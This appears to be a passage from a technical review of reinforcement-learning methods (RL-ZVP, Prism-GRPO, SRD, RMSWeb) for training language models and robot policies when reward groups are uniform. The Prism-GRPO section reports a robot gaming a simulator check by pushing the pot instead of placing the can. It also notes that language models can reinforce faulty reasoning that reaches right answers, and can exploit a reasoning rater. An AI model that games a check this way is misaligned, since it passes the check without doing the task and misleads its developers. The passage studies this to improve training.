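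A critic doesn't have to be as large as the policy. *Odysseus* (2026) used PPO to train an eight-billion-parameter model to play part of *Super Mario Land*, with a small image-processing network as the critic. The model improved more, and more steadily, than it did with GRPO or another method without a critic. The comparison covers only one scenario in the game's first level.

These results come mainly from long tasks, where each attempt takes a lot of computation. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (2026) compared PPO, which trains a critic, with GRPO, which doesn't, at different batch sizes. Critics helped at small compute budgets, even after counting the computation used to train them, but at large budgets GRPO matched PPO with less computation. GRPO needed larger batches to catch up on longer tasks. Critics don't help with tasks that the policy always fails.

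### RL-ZVP: rewarding or penalising the whole group

Le, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *No Prompt Left Behind*, give uniform groups an advantage without any baseline. Their method, RL-ZVP, uses ordinary GRPO for mixed groups. In a uniform group, the advantage of token t is

Aₜ = α · Hₜ if all the answers are correct

Aₜ = −α · (Hmax − Hₜ) if all the answers are wrong

where Hₜ is the entropy of the policy's next-token probabilities at that position, Hmax is the highest such entropy in the answer, and α is usually 0.1. Suppose Hmax is 3. A token with an entropy of 2 gets +0.2 in a correct answer and −0.1 in a wrong one. A token with an entropy of 0.1 gets +0.01 and −0.29.

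Le and colleagues chose these weights because tokens with high entropy often mark points where the reasoning could take another direction. These tokens get the largest reward in a correct answer, and the smallest penalty in a wrong one so that the policy can try those directions again.

As Nie and colleagues showed with their fixed baseline, penalising all-wrong groups can help on average. The effect on the weights is easiest to see if every wrong answer gets the same penalty c. The average score vector s over all answers is zero, and the correct answers contribute ∇θ p to that average, so

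(1 − p) · E[s | wrong] = −∇θ p

A penalty of c therefore moves the weights, on average, by c · ∇θ p/(1 − p), which raises the success rate. But if the policy never solves the prompt, ∇θ p is zero and the penalty only adds noise by moving probability from the sampled wrong answers to other wrong answers. If the policy solves the prompt very rarely, ∇θ p is tiny and most of the update is noise.

Le and colleagues trained two Qwen3 base models on maths. The table gives average accuracy on six tests. The filtering methods needed more sampling to make as many updates as RL-ZVP.

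| Method | 1.7B model | Answers sampled | 8B model | Answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.1% | 172,000 | 49.9% | 541,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 32.9% | 422,000 | 49.6% | 2,859,000 |
| GRESO | 32.4% | 272,000 | 49.0% | 2,159,000 |
| RL-ZVP | 33.9% | 172,000 | 55.1% | 541,000 |

On the larger model, RL-ZVP beat dynamic sampling by 5.5 points using about a fifth as many answers. Its largest gain over GRPO was 8.61 points, on OlympiadBench. On the smaller model, it beat dynamic sampling by only one point.

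Le and colleagues also compare the methods at similar sampling budgets, where RL-ZVP scores 20 points higher than dynamic sampling on the larger model. That comparison is weak evidence of how dynamic sampling performs over a full run. The policy solved only about 2% of the problems at first, so dynamic sampling needed about 50 times the usual number of answers to fill a batch, and it made 32 updates while RL-ZVP made 1,056. If the longer run in the table started the same way, its remaining batches needed only about four times the usual number. The dynamic-sampling model scored 68% on MATH-500 after those 32 updates, so many of its early failures were probably due to answer format. A short period of ordinary GRPO at the start might have avoided much of the extra sampling.

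The ablation used the smaller model and three of the tests. RL-ZVP averaged 49.9%, compared with 46.8% for GRPO, and most of that difference came from AMC23, which has 40 problems. Leaving out either the all-correct or the all-wrong groups lowered the average to between 47% and 48%. Replacing the entropy-based advantages with +1 and −1 lowered it to 46.9%. Le and colleagues conclude that simply rewarding correct answers and penalising wrong ones isn't enough. But an advantage of 1 is much larger than most of the ones it replaced. A run with small, constant advantages would show whether the entropy weights matter or only the size of the advantages.

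The size of α matters. The average was 46.8% with α at 0.05 and 45.8% with α at 0.30, so RL-ZVP beat GRPO only in a fairly narrow range of α.

Rewarding all-correct groups also makes the policy more certain of answers it already gives, which could add to entropy collapse. The formula limits this because a token's reward shrinks to zero as its entropy does. On the larger model, entropy fell sharply and then levelled off after about 300 updates, while accuracy kept rising. A longer run would better test whether the limit holds, since all-correct groups become more common as the policy improves.

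### Prism-GRPO: ranking attempts with the same outcome

A finer reward can separate attempts that a pass-or-fail check scores equally. In Prism-GRPO, which trains robot-control policies, Deng and colleagues give each attempt the reward

R = success + λ · q

where success is 0 or 1, q is a quality score from 0 to 1, and λ is 0.2. Failures score between 0 and 0.2 and successes between 1 and 1.2, so even a clumsy success beats the tidiest failure. The default quality score depends on the greatest force applied to any object other than the target, with less force giving a higher score.

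Prism-GRPO subtracts the average reward of the other attempts from each attempt's reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts fail, seven with q = 0.5 and one with q = 0.9. The attempt with q = 0.9 gets +0.08 and the others get −0.01 each. Dividing by the standard deviation would give +2.65 and −0.38 whatever the value of λ, the same problem Lee and colleagues found with length penalties.

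The finer reward also puts a limit on the cost of sampling. With 0/1 rewards, the expected number of attempts per usable group grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. With the combined reward, a group is unusable only if its attempts also tie on quality. If t is the probability of such a tie when every attempt succeeds, then the expected number of attempts approaches

G / (1 − t)

as p approaches 1. With groups of eight, this is 8 if ties never happen and 16 if half of the all-success groups tie. The corresponding formula near p = 0 uses the probability of a tie when every attempt fails.

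This theorem is about how often a group produces an update, so it would also hold if q were replaced with random numbers. Deng and colleagues tested random scores on two tasks, using a success measure that discounts unwanted contacts. On the first task, training with random scores reached GRPO's level with 24% fewer attempts than GRPO needed, and training with the real quality score reached it with 41% fewer. On the second, training with random scores never reached GRPO's level, while training with the real score reached it with 56% fewer attempts. A meaningful score therefore helped more reliably than breaking ties at random.

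In the main experiment, on four simulated tasks with five random seeds each, Prism-GRPO needed 22–56% fewer attempts to match the best success rate of GRPO with dynamic sampling. The largest reduction was on a pot-lifting task, where GRPO discarded 70% of its earliest batches and about 20% later. Prism-GRPO discarded almost nothing at first and about 14% later.

The same experiments show a danger of rewarding every success equally. In one task, the robot should lift a can and place it beside a pot, but the simulator checks only whether the can ends up beside the pot, so the robot can pass by pushing the pot toward the can. Deng and colleagues adapted RL-ZVP to robot actions and found that the robot used this shortcut 20.0% of the time in RL-ZVP's worst run, compared with 7.0% for GRPO and 1.3% for Prism-GRPO. In 25 trials per method on a real robot, the RL-ZVP policy used the shortcut five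 times, the GRPO policy once and the Prism-GRPO policy never. Language models have a similar problem when faulty reasoning leads to the right number, because RL-ZVP reinforces every answer in a group that passes the check.

A quality score can also reward the wrong behaviour. A robot arm that never moves exerts no force, so if every attempt fails, the default score favours doing nothing. Groups with both successes and failures counteract this, since any success earns at least 0.8 more than any failure. Deng and colleagues prove that the combined update increases success if improving quality doesn't work against it, but they assume this condition and don't check it in the full model. Text has no direct equivalent of contact force, so developers of language models would have to use something like another model's rating of the reasoning, which the policy might learn to exploit.

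### Self-Retrospection Distillation: learning to predict mistakes

Zhang, Chen and colleagues get a training signal from the content of an attempt as well as its reward. In Self-Retrospection Distillation (SRD), the policy attempts a task and also writes a prediction of what might go wrong, based only on the task description. A copy of the same model then reads the attempt, the correct answer and, if there is one, a note on the error. With this information, the copy calculates its own probabilities for each token of the prediction. Training moves the policy's probabilities toward the copy's. Because this doesn't compare attempts with one another, it also works when they all get the same reward.

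Their programming runs with Qwen3.5 didn't use dynamic sampling, and at least 37% of the groups were uniform at every model size. Training with rewards alone left the smallest model at 0.0% on the training problems, and adding SRD raised this to 60.6% with the same number of attempts.

Part of that gain may come from the correct answers given to the copy. Rewards only indicate whether an attempt was right, whereas the copy's predictions can contain hints about specific training problems. Tests on new problems are therefore better evidence. Adding SRD to GRPO raised the average on three maths tests from 46.2% to 56.3% for a four-billion-parameter model, and from 55.1% to 64.6% for a nine-billion-parameter one. Access to correct answers isn't enough to explain these scores, because a method that trains the policy to imitate a copy given a correct solution, without SRD's predictions, reached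 only 41.8% and 39.7%.

These maths runs used dynamic sampling, so SRD may help for reasons unrelated to uniform groups. They also used only SRD's mistake predictions, which are trained on failed attempts, so this version, as described, would learn nothing extra from an all-correct group. The full version also uses successful attempts to teach the policy to predict what knowledge a task requires, but this sometimes lowered success. With one training algorithm, predicting mistakes raised success on simulated household tasks from 62.8% to 68.5%, and adding predictions of required knowledge lowered it to 55.9%. With GRPO, the full version did best. Each result comes from a single seed, so the difference between the algorithms is uncertain.

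### RMSWeb: imitating the correct action

The most direct way to help a policy that keeps failing is to show it what to do. In *RMSWeb*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train web-browsing agents from recorded situations, each with a known correct next action. The policy proposes several actions for each situation. An exact match gets a reward of 1.0, an action that gets the essentials right gets 0.7, the right type of action with a wrong key detail gets 0.3, and anything else gets 0.

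The software uses a group for GRPO only if its rewards vary enough and at least one action is good enough. Without the second condition, a single action with a reward of 0.3 among seven with a reward of 0 would get an advantage of about +2.47, even though it is wrong. Prism-GRPO learns from rankings among failures but keeps their advantages small.

For up to 64 rejected groups per batch, the software adds an imitation loss

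L = −(1/n) Σ log πθ(aₜ)

where a₁ to aₙ are the tokens of the correct action, each with its probability given the tokens before it. If the policy gives the correct action a low probability, this loss changes the weights a lot. If the policy already prefers that action, the loss has little effect, but it helps to keep other updates from undoing what the policy has learned.

The table gives success rates on three sets of web tasks for an eight-billion-parameter model.

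| Training | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | WebTailBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 82.7% | 59.4% | 55.4% |
| *DAPO* | 84.9% | 62.7% | 54.7% |
| RMSWeb without imitation | 84.7% | 60.6% | 56.7% |
| Full RMSWeb | 86.4% | 66.4% | 57.7% |

Imitation added between 1.0 and 5.9 points. Without it, RMSWeb did worse than *DAPO* on two of the three sets, slightly on one and clearly on the other, so requiring a good action in each group doesn't seem to be enough by itself. The scores average three evaluations of each trained model, so they don't account for variation between training runs.

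RMSWeb uses the policy's sampled actions only to determine which situations need imitation. The imitation loss doesn't use those actions, so RMSWeb adds outside supervision and doesn't extract more from the failed attempts. An experiment that imitated the correct action in every situation, without any reinforcement learning, would show how much the sampling contributes. AR3PO reuses old correct answers, so it doesn't need outside examples, but this works only for prompts that the policy has solved before.

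Imitation also needs a correct action for every situation, but a situation may have more than one. If the recorded action uses a site's search box and the policy reaches the same page through a menu, the reward can count the policy's action as wrong. Liu, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their reward can't credit valid strategies that differ from the recorded one, and suggest training in a live browser with rewards for completing the whole task.
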